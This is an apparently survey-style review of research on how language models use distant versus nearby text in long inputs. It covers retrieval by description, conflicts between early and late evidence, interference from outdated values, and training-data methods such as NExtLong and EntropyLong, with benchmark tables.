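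A model's performance also fell when Wang, Kojima and colleagues, in *Lost in the Distance*, inserted unrelated sentences between two facts it had to connect. *Lost-in-Distance* reports that the distance between facts also affects performance on questions about networks, such as which connections two points have in common. A question about who could have dug up Jonas's money may therefore be harder when the facts are in chapters 2, 9 and 16 than when they are all in one chapter, even if the model can find each fact on its own.

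### Exact words and descriptions

The tests above mostly let the model search for words from the question. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, compared this with questions that only describe the target. Oskin hid a seven-digit code in a long text, linked it to a particular word, and added three similar codes as decoys. One question used the exact word, and the other described the same thing without sharing any important word with the passage. For example, if the passage is about a cat, the question might mention a pet.

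The table shows how often each model returned the right code. The farthest position was 32,000 tokens back for Mistral-7B and 128,000 for the two Llama models:

| Question and distance | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens back | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description, 5,000 tokens back | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Description, 20,000 tokens back | not reported | 17% | 75% |
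| Description, farthest position | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| Exact word, farthest position | 89% | 94% | 94% |

The models could connect the description to the passage when the passage was close to the question, and they could find a distant passage if the question used its exact word. But they almost never connected a description to a distant passage. The larger Llama model handled descriptions over longer distances, but it too failed at 128,000 tokens. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model was tested with a different filler text at the farthest position, so distance may not account for all of its decline.

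The shape of a position curve can therefore depend on how the tester words the question. "Where did Jonas bury the money?" shares three important words (ignoring tense) with the sentence "Jonas buried the money under the mill." "Where did the ferryman's son hide his savings?" may share none with it, though it asks for the same fact. A model could show a nearly flat curve for the first question and a steep one for the second.

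When Oskin had the models first write down the name of the thing the question described, correct answers at the farthest position rose from 9 to 56 out of 81 for Mistral-7B and from 13 to 61 out of 81 for Llama-3.1-8B. Given a correct name, the Llama model returned the right code in all 59 cases. The model could still retrieve the distant passage, but the description alone was usually not enough.

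### How recent models score on long inputs

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8K to 1 million tokens. The tests cover retrieval, combining scattered facts, multi-step reasoning, questions about documents and code, and several other skills. The overall score combines results on basic skills, applied tasks, and a set of realistic tasks at their original lengths. The paper came out in May 2026, so it does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable.

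| Model | Overall, 8K–128K | Overall, 8K–1M | Basic skills, 8K–128K | Basic skills, 8K–1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.10 | 70.55 | 88.96 | 77.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.83 | 68.52 | 86.36 | 66.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.63 | 67.77 | 89.41 | 78.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.71 | 58.20 | 88.00 | 58.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.56 | 59.11 | 82.46 | 56.62 |

Scores on the basic skills (retrieval, combining facts and multi-step reasoning) fall more than overall scores, partly because the realistic tasks make up a third of the overall score and do not change with the length limit. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were less than two points apart on basic skills up to 128K tokens, but 20 points apart when the range extended to a million.

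Each score is an average over the whole range of lengths, so the score up to a million tokens includes the results on shorter inputs. This makes the decline look smaller than it is. In the retrieval test, where the model has to handle eight similar items, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 84.96 for lengths up to 128K and 49.67 for lengths up to a million. The lengths are weighted by the number of tokens they span, which lets us work out the average beyond 128K:

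(49.67 × 1,016 − 84.96 × 120) / 896 ≈ 45

Here 120, 896 and 1,016 are the widths, in thousands of tokens, of the ranges 8K to 128K, 128K to 1M and 8K to 1M. The model's retrieval score on the longer inputs was thus about half its score on the shorter ones. Its score for learning from examples in the input was still 98.32 over the full range, so its performance did not decline equally on every task.

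These results can't show whether the models favour nearby text, because a longer input tends to put the evidence farther from the question and adds irrelevant text to search through. Huang and colleagues also cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model's window, which may have removed the evidence. To measure recency bias, a tester would have to keep the input length fixed at a million tokens and move the evidence within it.

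Models that write out their reasoning generally lost less of their score on long inputs. Eleven of the 15 reasoning models lost under 25% of their overall score when the range grew from 128K to a million tokens, while the 11 non-reasoning models lost about 20% to 60%. One possible reason, suggested by Oskin's experiment, is that a model that writes before answering can turn a description into a name and then search for that name. But the reasoning models may also differ from the others in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the reasoning.

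## When nearby and distant text point to different answers

A conflict test can show whether a model used nearby or distant text because each passage supports a different answer. If chapter 2 and the recap in chapter 27 both support the answer "under the mill", that answer can't show which passage the model used. Moving evidence to different positions within irrelevant filler can't show this either, because the filler contains no competing answer.

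Tests in which nearby and distant text conflict have found that models can rely too much or too little on the nearby text. Some models keep to the usual meaning of a phrase even though they can identify a distant scene that rules it out. Many models return outdated values when the newest one is near the end of the input.

### A phrase with two meanings

Each text in MWE-ECL, a test by He and colleagues, ends with a sentence like "Riley spilled the beans", and each phrase has two possible opening scenes. An opening about a warehouse of dried beans makes the literal meaning right, while one about a team guarding secret plans for a product launch makes the figurative meaning right. The model must choose whether Riley scattered actual beans or revealed a secret. The final sentence and the answer options are the same for both scenes, so only the opening determines the right answer.

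The test asks three matched questions. One asks which scene the document described, which measures access. Another replaces the scene with a note that gives no useful background, which shows the model's default reading. The last includes the scene and asks what the sentence means, which measures use. The main result is the override rate:

override rate = wrong defaults that the scene corrects / all wrong defaults

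Overall accuracy would hide much of the problem. Each phrase has one literal and one figurative scene, so a model that ignored the scenes and always chose the figurative reading would be right half the time but have an override rate of zero.

The English test has 25 phrases and seven filler lengths from zero to about 128,000 tokens, which makes 350 inputs per model. These are the results for inputs where the model's default was wrong:

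| Model | Wrong defaults | Scene identified | Reading corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 175 | 98.9% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 177 | 99.4% | 87.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 180 | 100% | 91.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 178 | 100% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 170 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 174 | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7 | 171 | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 174 | 100% | 100% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro had an 18-point gap between access and use, the only gap that was statistically significant after correcting for testing eight models. Adding the scene rarely made a correct default answer wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worst on this measure, with 4 errors in 175.

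The three models with no gap were also the only ones run with their providers' default settings. He and colleagues turned off extended thinking for the other five, which may explain some of the difference. The perfect scores also depended on the choice of phrases. On 30 further phrases, which no human annotators had checked, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1 corrected only 88% of their wrong defaults.

A smaller test with ten Chinese phrases gave similar results. Three models corrected all of their wrong defaults, DeepSeek V4 Flash corrected nearly all, and the other four corrected 77–90%. However, those four identified the scene in only 92–99% of inputs, so some of their errors may come from failing to find it.

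Because the model answered the questions in separate calls, it could have found the scene in one and missed it in another. He and colleagues checked this by asking three models about the scene and the sentence in a single prompt, with 64K and 128K of filler. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified every scene but misread 8–10% of the sentences. If all those errors fell on the half of the inputs where its default was wrong, it misread 16–20% of that half, about the same rate as in the main test. The gap between accuracy on the scene and on the sentence was 4–6 points for MiniMax-M3 and zero for GLM-5.1.

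### Is distance to blame?

DeepSeek V4 Pro corrected all of its wrong defaults with no filler, 85% with 512 tokens of filler, 77% with 2K and 79% with 128K. The drop came within the first page or two of filler, and another 126,000 tokens made no clear difference. Gemma-4-26B declined more gradually, from 100% at 512 tokens to 92% at 8K and 80% at 128K. Each percentage comes from about 25 inputs, so a single input changes it by about 4 points.

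In a small trial with Qwen3.6-35B, He and colleagues moved the scene closer to the final sentence. With 32K of filler, the model corrected 90% of wrong defaults when the scene was at the start, but only 70% when it was in the middle or late in the input. If distance were the main problem, moving the scene closer should have helped. The trial had only 20 inputs at each position, too few to settle the question.

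The errors suggest another cause. Five phrases ("cold feet", "silver lining", "throw in the towel", "elephant in the room" and "green light") account for 61 of the 104 misreadings across all eight models, and the literal meaning was right in all 61. In each of the 19 errors on "cold feet", the model identified the literal scene when asked, yet chose the figurative meaning whether or not that scene was included. The final sentence fits either meaning, so the preference for the figurative one must come mainly from training.

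### Three rivals to distant text

A model that disregards chapter 2 may be following nearby words, a habit or fact it learned in training, or a later correction. These call for different tests:

| Rival | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby words | Villagers in chapter 29 keep talking about a well | Move or delete those words |
| Learned habit or fact | "Cold feet" usually means nerves | Ask without the distant scene |
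| Later correction | In chapter 29, Jonas moves the money to the well | Ask for the old and new places separately |

He and colleagues replaced neutral filler with 16 hints that favoured the wrong meaning, to see how much other text could sway the models. The hints lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy by 38 points without the scene, but by only 10 points when the scene was present and the model could identify it, so the scene protected it considerably. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell by 8 points, but it also identified the scene 14 points less often, so part of its problem was accessing the scene. Among five other models, the change in accuracy ranged from a 6-point fall to a 2-point rise.

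A model can also answer from facts it learned in training rather than from its input. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models with false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital. Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the statement and the question made Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, follow the false statement 93% of the time instead of 29%. The same change made some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models follow the false statement less often, by as much as 28 and 39 percentage points. Rewording the question could change how often a model relied on memory by up to 95 points. A single prompt therefore can't show how much a model generally relies on its input.

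Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, found that two older models answered from memory more often as irrelevant text made the input longer, even when a passage in the input contradicted that memory. They also changed the position encoding to make distant tokens appear closer. This improved answers that had to come from the input but worsened those that had to come from memory, because the models started taking answers from irrelevant passages.

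### When the newest value is right

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested the opposite case, in which the latest text gives the right answer. Their inputs list values for up to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and "landform: dune". In the main experiment, all 46 categories receive between 3 and 400 values each, shuffled together, and the model must report the latest value for each category. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older memories get in the way of newer ones.

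Each time the number of values doubled, accuracy fell by roughly the same number of points. With few values per category, most wrong answers were values from just before the latest one. As the number grew, the models returned much older values and eventually some that were not in the list.

With 400 values per category, the list has 18,400 entries, and a category's latest value is on average only about 46 entries from the end. The last 2% of the list contains the latest value of nearly every category and only about eight values for each. The error in this task is relying too little on that recent text, so deleting the other 98% of the list should make the task much easier.

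List length alone doesn't explain the errors. Wang and Sun kept the list the same and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect when asked about two categories but got less than 5% right when asked about all 46. Asking about more categories also requires a longer answer, so the experiment doesn't separate interference from a limit on how many items a model can handle at once.

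Telling models to forget the earlier values raised scores by less than 10 points at 100 values per category, and the wrong answers then tended to be values from just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange in which an assistant had already answered a question about the earlier values worked much better. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 values as it normally did at 30–45.

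Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value in the same kind of list. Average accuracy was about 94% on both questions with three values per category, but with 300 it fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model had a lower overall score for the latest values, although the gap was small for Claude 4.5 Opus, which scored 170 out of 188 for the latest values and 178 for the first.

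Interference alone may not explain some of the largest differences. OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values but 22 for latest ones. A model would score about 22 if it answered perfectly with three values per category and got nothing right with ten or more. A drop that abrupt could have another cause, such as failing to give any value, which accounted for 42.5% of all errors on latest values.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Changes* that some newer models can handle many updates, at least when the question asks for only one value. After 256 outdated values, GPT-4o returned an old one in 32 of 36 cases, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at greater length, got all 36 right. GPT-4o also got all 36 right when the requested item had no earlier values, so the updates caused its errors.

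Stronger models still often failed when no line stated the current value. Guo and colleagues gave them logs of 2,048 operations, many of which moved parcels or software files between 16 slots, and asked what one slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine of its replies ran out of space. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they received the final contents directly.

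All 13 of Opus's wrong answers were items that had once been in the slot. This is weak evidence that Opus is biased toward old information, because the slot's contents change so often that almost any of the 16 items would have been there at some point. The test mainly measures whether a model can follow a long chain of changes.

### How old values can win together

Returning an old value doesn't necessarily mean that a model favours early text. Guo and colleagues use a one-layer model to show how several old values can outweigh the current one together. If the current value has an attention score of s and each of k old values has a score of r, the current value's share of their combined weight is:

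share = exp(s) / (exp(s) + k · exp(r))

Suppose the current value's attention score is 1 higher than each old value's. The current value then gets 73% of the attention when there is one old value, 25% when there are eight, and 4% when there are 64. The old values together can get most of the attention even though the current value gets more than any one of them.

Some of the errors fit this account. When Qwen2.5-7B wrongly returned one of eight old values, it chose the most recent of them 44% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice, and it never chose the first. A model can therefore favour recent text and still fail to return the latest value.

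The model may also have the right value available when it gives the wrong one. Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to identify the current value just before the answer. When the models returned old values, the probe gave the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. With shuffled labels, the average was 3–6%. This is the same gap between access and use that He and colleagues measured without reading internal states, although a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

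Redirecting attention from the old values to the current one raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 42% to 89%, so attention affects which value the model chooses. But this method needs a separate program to identify the current value first. Adding that value to the prompt as a reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 65%. In Mistral-7B, accuracy was 98% with the reminder and 81% with redirected attention.

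Nearby text can also make a model more likely to give an outdated answer. In another test, a user changes a preference and later mentions the old choice, adding that it is "no longer current". Qwen2.5-7B answered with the old choice 15% of the time when this remark came 20–32 messages before the question, and 37% of the time when it came 2–8 messages before. GPT-4o never answered with the old choice in either case.

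### Which statement has authority

When two passages conflict, the right answer depends on what they mean and what the question asks. Suppose chapter 2 of a novel says that Jonas buried money at a mill. If chapter 29 contains only a rumour that the money is in a well, the model should go with chapter 2. If Jonas moves the money to the well in chapter 29, the well is the right answer to "Where is the money now?", but the mill is still the right answer to "Where did Jonas first bury it?" The evidence is in the same two chapters each time, so a model that always favoured the earlier text, or always the later text, would get some of these questions wrong.

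Medical records raise the same problem. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) include a question about why doctors withheld a blood thinner during a particular hospital stay. The answer is in an earlier record, but a later one shows that the patient had restarted the drug. The researchers compared several ways of choosing which records to give a model. As the evidence lay further back, accuracy fell most when the model received only the most recent records.

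Models can follow rules about which instruction takes priority when the prompt states them. In a planning test by Guo and colleagues, a project's own requirement outranks a shared default, even if the default comes later. Four reasoning models each chose the best option in 88–95 of 96 cases, and the remaining replies were missing or unusable. The histories had at most 96 instructions, so the test doesn't show whether models can apply such rules across a very long input.

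Without explicit rules, models have to rely on cues such as dates and sources. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that most models followed dates better than statements about reliability, and that they generally did better when the newest source came last. By contrast, *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models were less likely to abandon their initial belief when the evidence supporting it came first.

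Sometimes neither statement has more authority, and a good answer would mention both. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested whether models do this by placing two conflicting statements in texts of about 1,000 to 25,000 words. In the shorter texts, the models almost always gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt asked for only a name, which discouraged them from mentioning the conflict, but they still left most conflicts unmentioned when the researchers removed that instruction.

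## Training data meant to weaken reliance on nearby text

Several teams have changed training data to make models use distant text more. Some spread the parts of a text far apart, and others select long documents whose later parts depend on earlier ones. Both approaches have raised scores on long inputs, mostly by making models better at finding a particular passage. It is much less clear that the scores rose because the models relied less on nearby text.

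### Why ordinary training does little to encourage looking far back

Nearby words are enough to predict most tokens, so learning to use chapter 2 when predicting chapter 28 lowers a model's loss on only a few of them. Training therefore does little to encourage this.

Even very long documents usually contain few tokens that distant text makes much easier to predict. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Long Documents Matter?*, searched 3 million documents of at least 128K tokens for these "key tokens". Only 7.2% of the documents had more than 3% key tokens, and 1.7% had more than 5%.

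Long documents are also scarce, so developers often fill a long training sequence by joining short texts. Gao and colleagues built NExtLong's training data from two collections, Cosmopedia and FineWeb-Edu. In a sample of 8 million documents from each, every Cosmopedia document and 99.2% of the FineWeb-Edu documents had at most 8,192 tokens. A 128K-token sequence of such documents holds at least 16 of them. If they are unrelated, a model can predict the last one well without using the others.

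### Spreading a document out among distractors

NExtLong turns a short document into a long one in four steps:

1. Split the document at line breaks and group the paragraphs into chunks, each no longer than a set limit.
2. Split the documents in the training collection in the same way, and find the chunks most similar to each chunk of the original document.
3. Insert these similar chunks, the distractors, after the chunk they resemble and before the next chunk of the document.
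4. Train the model on the resulting 128K-token sequence with ordinary next-token prediction.

The best chunk limit was 2,048. Gao and colleagues don't give a unit, but their formula for the number of distractors uses characters. If the limit is also in characters, it is about 500 tokens. A limit of 1,024 worked better on 128K inputs but worse on 8K and 16K inputs.

Suppose a short story is split into eight chunks. In the first, Jonas buries his money under the mill, and in the second, his sister goes there to look for it. If the chunks are spread evenly over 128K tokens, these two begin about 16,000 tokens apart, with distractor passages about other people's hidden money between them. To predict where the sister goes, the model has to connect her to the right story and ignore the other hiding places. The training sequence doesn't mark which passages belong together. The story makes up only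 about 3% of the sequence, so most of the training still consists of predicting distractors.

Gao and colleagues tested the five versions of Llama-3-8B on five kinds of HELMET task and on RULER, a set of 13 artificial long-context tasks. Many RULER tasks are needle tests, where a model must find a short piece of information hidden in a long text. The average below covers all six scores, including the recall and LongQA scores given earlier.

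| Version | Average | Learning from examples | Re-ranking | Questions with search results | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.85 | 71.24 | 19.18 | 58.67 | 76.68 |
| KNN | 50.97 | 60.28 | 18.77 | 56.00 | 74.30 |
| ICLM | 50.37 | 72.36 | 14.04 | 54.48 | 69.14 |
| Quest | 55.25 | 72.08 | 22.35 | 57.47 | 76.63 |
| NExtLong | 62.58 | 81.76 | 31.47 | 60.91 | 81.50 |

Before this training, the model averaged 13.37, because most of the inputs were longer than its 8K window. Training on random combinations of texts, with the position encoding adjusted for longer inputs, raised the average to 52.85. This increase is about 80% of NExtLong's total improvement, so most of the gain came simply from extending the window.

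Putting similar texts together was not enough to raise average scores. KNN and ICLM both do this, and both averaged lower than random combination. NExtLong beat Quest by 13.4 points on recall, its largest lead, but by only about 3.5 points on LongQA and on questions with search results. The recall tasks closely resemble NExtLong's training data, since both require a model to pick out one item from many similar ones.

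The choice of source texts also affected the LongQA score. When Gao and colleagues applied NExtLong to Cosmopedia alone, the score was 29.13, almost the same as the Standard version's 28.99. With FineWeb-Edu alone it was 34.46, and with both it was 37.30. For questions about books, changing the source texts therefore made about as much difference as changing how the texts were combined.

NExtLong also describes a version trained on sequences of up to 512K tokens. That version averaged 65.76, compared with 60.34 for a model trained on natural long documents. But it started from an earlier, 64K version of that model, so its score doesn't show that synthetic documents can replace natural ones entirely.

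### What the distractors contribute

Gao and colleagues tried placing each chunk before its distractors, after them, or at a random point among them:

| Position of the chunk | Average | Recall | Questions with search results | Learning from examples | LongQA | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62.58 | 82.56 | 60.91 | 81.76 | 37.30 | 81.50 |
| Last | 60.01 | 72.66 | 63.67 | 80.68 | 34.09 | 78.26 |
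| Random | 58.95 | 74.51 | 63.05 | 71.64 | 33.00 | 78.73 |

They suggest that putting each chunk before its distractors works best because it creates longer dependencies. However, if every chunk has the same number of distractors, neighbouring chunks are equally far apart in either order. The text just before each chunk does differ. The sister's search follows passages similar to the burial when chunks come before their distractors, and passages similar to the search itself when chunks come after them. Those similar passages may help the model predict the search.

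This could explain why putting the chunk last gave a better score on questions with search results (63.67 against 60.91). In those tasks, the model also has to use passages related to a question. Training sequences that often place useful related passages just before a chunk may be good practice for this, even though they give the model less reason to look far back.

Gao and colleagues also compared different distractors. They kept the chunks the same and filled the gaps with the most similar passages, less similar ones, random ones, or repeated copies of the chunk. The most similar passages gave the best results. The gaps were meant to be equally long in every version, so distance alone can't explain the benefit. The model may gain more from learning to tell the right passage from similar wrong ones.

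### Adding passages that reduce uncertainty

NExtLong assumes that the separated parts of a document help to predict one another, but doesn't check. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EntropyLong*, added such a check by measuring whether an earlier passage makes a model less uncertain about a later word. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words:

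H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v), summed over every possible next token v

EntropyLong first looks for tokens whose entropy is more than two standard deviations above the average for the document. It uses the 16 words on either side of each token as a search query and retrieves 32 candidate passages from a collection of over a billion documents. It then puts each candidate in front of the document and measures the entropy again. A passage stays only if:

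(H before − H after) / H before > 0.4

Suppose a model gives four hiding places a probability of 25% each. The entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If a retrieved passage raises the probability of one place to 90% and leaves the other three at about 3.3% each, the entropy falls by 69% to 0.43 nats, so EntropyLong keeps the passage. The average drop for the passages it kept was 68%. Finally, EntropyLong shuffles the kept passages and joins them in front of the document to make a 128K-token sequence.

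The check has two weaknesses. Entropy measures how sure the model is, whether or not it is right. A passage that made the model confident that the document's next word was "well" would pass even if the word was "mill". The method also tests each passage directly in front of the document, but the training sequence may put tens of thousands of tokens between them. A passage that helps from close by may not help at that distance, or may add nothing once the other passages are there.

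Jia and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 4 billion tokens of this data and compared it with versions trained on the same amount of data from Quest and NExtLong. These are their RULER scores:

| Training data | 8K | 32K | 128K | Average, 8K–128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quest | 91.39 | 84.37 | 60.11 | 80.53 |
| NExtLong | 89.99 | 86.04 | 77.99 | 85.22 |
| EntropyLong without the check | 91.44 | 86.29 | 79.47 | 85.82 |
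| EntropyLong | 91.50 | 88.95 | 81.26 | 87.37 |

The entropy check added 1.55 points to the average, but other results cast some doubt on that figure. When the check required a drop of only 20%, the average was 85.45, slightly lower than with no check. It was 86.14 with a 60% requirement and 86.47 with 80%. If stricter checking improved the data up to some best point, the scores should rise and then fall, so this uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs are not much smaller than the effect. Jia and colleagues also report the settings that scored best on RULER, which may make the final average slightly too high.

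Scores from the two papers can't be compared directly. NExtLong's RULER average is 81.50 in its own paper but 85.22 in the other, and Quest's is 76.63 in the NExtLong paper but 80.53 in the other. The training settings are nearly identical, and both averages differ by almost the same amount, so the two teams probably ran the benchmark differently. NExtLong's lead over Quest varies much less, at 4.9 points in its own paper and 4.7 in the other.

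### Selecting texts by attention

LongAttn leaves texts as they are and selects those whose tokens give a lot of attention to distant text. Wu and colleagues used it on books, code and scientific papers, ranking each kind separately. They then trained Llama 3 further on the selected texts together with some short ones. For comparison, they used random selection and Prospector, a method that looks for passages that lower the perplexity of later passages. The table gives average scores on eight needle tests with inputs of 32K tokens:

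| Selection method | 1 billion tokens | 3 billion | 5 billion | 10 billion | 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.0 | 76.9 | 78.2 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Prospector | 75.1 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 83.4 | – |
| LongAttn, 8B scoring model | 74.9 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 83.2 | – |
| LongAttn, 70B scoring model | 78.8 | 80.9 | 85.2 | 85.3 | – |

With the larger scoring model, 5 billion selected tokens scored higher than 20 billion random ones (85.2 against 81.8). With the smaller scoring model, LongAttn did about as well as Prospector, so choosing texts by attention had no clear advantage over choosing them by perplexity.

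The gain came mainly from two tests in which the model has to find one item among many similar ones. The model trained on 5 billion selected tokens scored 84.8 and 46.8 on these tests, compared with 66.2 and 22.4 for the model trained on 20 billion random tokens. On a test that required returning several values for one item, the model trained on selected data scored lower, at 78.8 compared with 93.3.

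Training on the larger random set also gave a higher score on LongBench, which includes question answering, summarising and code completion. The score was 28.23, compared with 27.46 for 5 billion tokens selected by LongAttn with the smaller scoring model and 26.78 with the larger one. Wu and colleagues suggest that LongBench doesn't show the advantage of the selected data because most of its texts are much shorter than 32K tokens. It's also possible that selection mainly helps with needle tests.

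### Comparing selection methods under the same conditions

Because each team uses its own texts, models and amount of training, it is hard to tell whose method works best. In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing data for the same model, Qwen2.5-3B. Each version trained on 6 billion tokens in 128K sequences, and they repeated every comparison with three random seeds. Eight of the methods drew on the same 3 million long documents, and the ninth packed documents together to fill each sequence. The table gives the average and standard deviation over the three runs:

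| Training data | HELMET | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with over 5% key tokens | 55.59 ± 0.55 | 81.31 ± 0.14 |
| LongFilter | 53.37 ± 0.30 | 79.68 ± 0.12 |
| Prospector | 51.98 ± 0.28 | 78.41 ± 0.05 |
| Random long documents | 51.05 ± 0.56 | 78.03 ± 0.08 |
| Packed documents | 50.31 ± 0.45 | 76.81 ± 0.28 |
| Chosen by a language model | 50.18 ± 0.41 | 77.46 ± 0.02 |
| Medium compressibility | 50.08 ± 0.79 | 77.68 ± 0.26 |
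| Medium perplexity | 49.62 ± 0.58 | 77.25 ± 0.12 |
| High perplexity | 47.41 ± 0.41 | 75.43 ± 0.12 |

The three methods that beat choosing long documents at random all measure how much earlier text improves predictions. LongFilter, for example, adds up how much the loss falls when the model receives a longer context. Asking a language model whether one passage depends on another did not help, and neither did general measures of text quality. Prospector's advantage was small, at 0.9 points on HELMET and 0.4 on RULER, although Jia and colleagues had to adapt it to longer documents.

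Selecting documents by their share of key tokens worked only when the selection was strict. In a separate set of runs, requiring more than 1%, 3% or 5% key tokens gave RULER scores of about 78.9, 80.34 and 81.34, respectively. Keeping the middle 60% of documents gave 77.91, no better than random selection. This may explain why the developers of OLMo 3, an open model, had found no clear benefit from a similar filter. Jia and colleagues also checked whether the best method's scores came from choosing more books or papers. Restoring the original mix of sources changed the scores by at most 0.3 points.

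Selecting training text by key tokens raised HELMET recall on 128K inputs from 62.8 to 83.5. This is good evidence that text with more long-range dependence makes better training data, at least for retrieval. Scores on long-document question answering changed by at most 1.1 points at any input length. On RULER tasks that require following variables or counting words across the input, the model trained on the selected text did slightly worse at 128K than one trained on random long documents.

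The comparison does not include NExtLong or EntropyLong. It also omits LongAttn and LADM, because their attention statistics are difficult to compute at 128K tokens. It therefore supports the idea behind these methods more than the methods themselves. Jia and colleagues also did not measure how the trained models spread their attention.

### When longer training windows help and hurt

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, looked at the length of the training window instead. They trained small models (20 million to 750 million parameters) from scratch on books, cutting the text into sequences of 512, 1,024 and so on up to 32,768 tokens. At each model size, every version trained on 10 billion tokens from the same books, with the same number of updates.

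As the window grew longer, results improved and then worsened. Scores on language understanding and multiple-choice questions peaked at about 2,048 tokens, while loss on ordinary text was lowest at about 8,192. All four model sizes showed this pattern, and Uzunoglu and colleagues also found it with two other kinds of position encoding.

They measured the decline on short inputs, though. The multiple-choice questions averaged 65 tokens and the language understanding tasks 135. The best window also depended on the length of the test text:

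| Test text | Average length | Best training window |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 28 tokens | 512 |
| LAMBADA | 88 tokens | 2,048 |
| Wikipedia passages | 504 tokens | 8,192 |

The results show that long training windows can make a model worse at short tasks, but not that they make it worse at using distant text. A model trained with the longest window might still be best at answering a question about a whole novel.

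To test whether sequence length itself was responsible, Uzunoglu and colleagues built equally long sequences from 512-token pieces of different books. With this stitched text, the loss hardly changed as the window grew, staying within 0.07 of its value at 512 tokens. Both the improvement and the decline therefore required distant text connected to the text being predicted. They ran this control only on the two smallest model sizes and measured only the loss on ordinary text, not question answering.

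Their explanation is that a model with useful information in its input has less need to store that information in its weights. They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3 models on exam questions, each with eight short passages. In some versions all eight came from the same subject as the question, and in others none did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, training with relevant passages changed accuracy as follows:

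| Passages in the test | Trained with irrelevant passages | Trained with relevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| Support the right answer | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| None | 54.4% | 49.1% |
| Support a wrong answer | 39.0% | 22.3% |

Training on relevant passages made the model better at using its input but also easier to mislead. Each passage was a single sentence, and all eight totaled only about 200 tokens, so the experiment tests how much a model relies on its input instead of its memory and doesn't distinguish its use of distant text from its use of nearby text.

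Scores on short tasks fell much less, if at all, in the studies that extended an existing model. NExtLong's average on seven short-text benchmarks was 63.75 before the training and 63.83 after. In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, all the versions trained only on long sequences lost 0.6 to 1.1 points from an original average of 60.1. Making two-thirds of the training data short text kept the average at 59.8 and preserved the benefit of selecting long documents by key tokens.

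### Does less attention to nearby text cause the gains?

None of these five studies changes only the share of attention on the last third while keeping the training data the same. In the NExtLong comparison, the training texts changed too. Practice at picking the right passage from similar ones could have improved the scores directly, and the share may have fallen because the model got better at finding evidence earlier in the book.

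Attention measurements from EntropyLong fit this account. Jia and colleagues placed a correct answer at five points spread across a long input and measured how much attention the model gave it. EntropyLong's model gave the answer more attention than NExtLong's did at every point, by 12.5% to 44.4%. The model seems to have become better at attending to the answer wherever it was, because a general shift away from nearby text should have reduced attention to the answer when it was close to the end. But the two models had trained on different data, so this comparison can't establish the cause either.

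Uzunoglu and colleagues came closest to a causal test in another fine-tuning experiment. They kept the training data the same, with eight relevant passages per question, but updated only the attention weights in one version of the model and only the feed-forward weights in the other. The feed-forward layers process each position separately, and researchers often associate them with stored knowledge. Across three model sizes, the attention-only version scored 2.2 to 9.0 points higher with helpful passages and 5.9 to 12.0 points lower with misleading ones.

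The experiment shows that changing the attention parts of a model can make it rely more on its input. But those parts determine both how much attention each token receives and what information the model takes from it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of attention weights. It also used only about 200 tokens of passages, so it can't show what would happen if a model shifted its attention from the end of a novel to the beginning.

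Guo and colleagues redirected attention from outdated values to the current one without further training, and accuracy rose. In that task, the current value always comes after the outdated ones, so the improvement came from moving attention to the right passage, which was later in the text.

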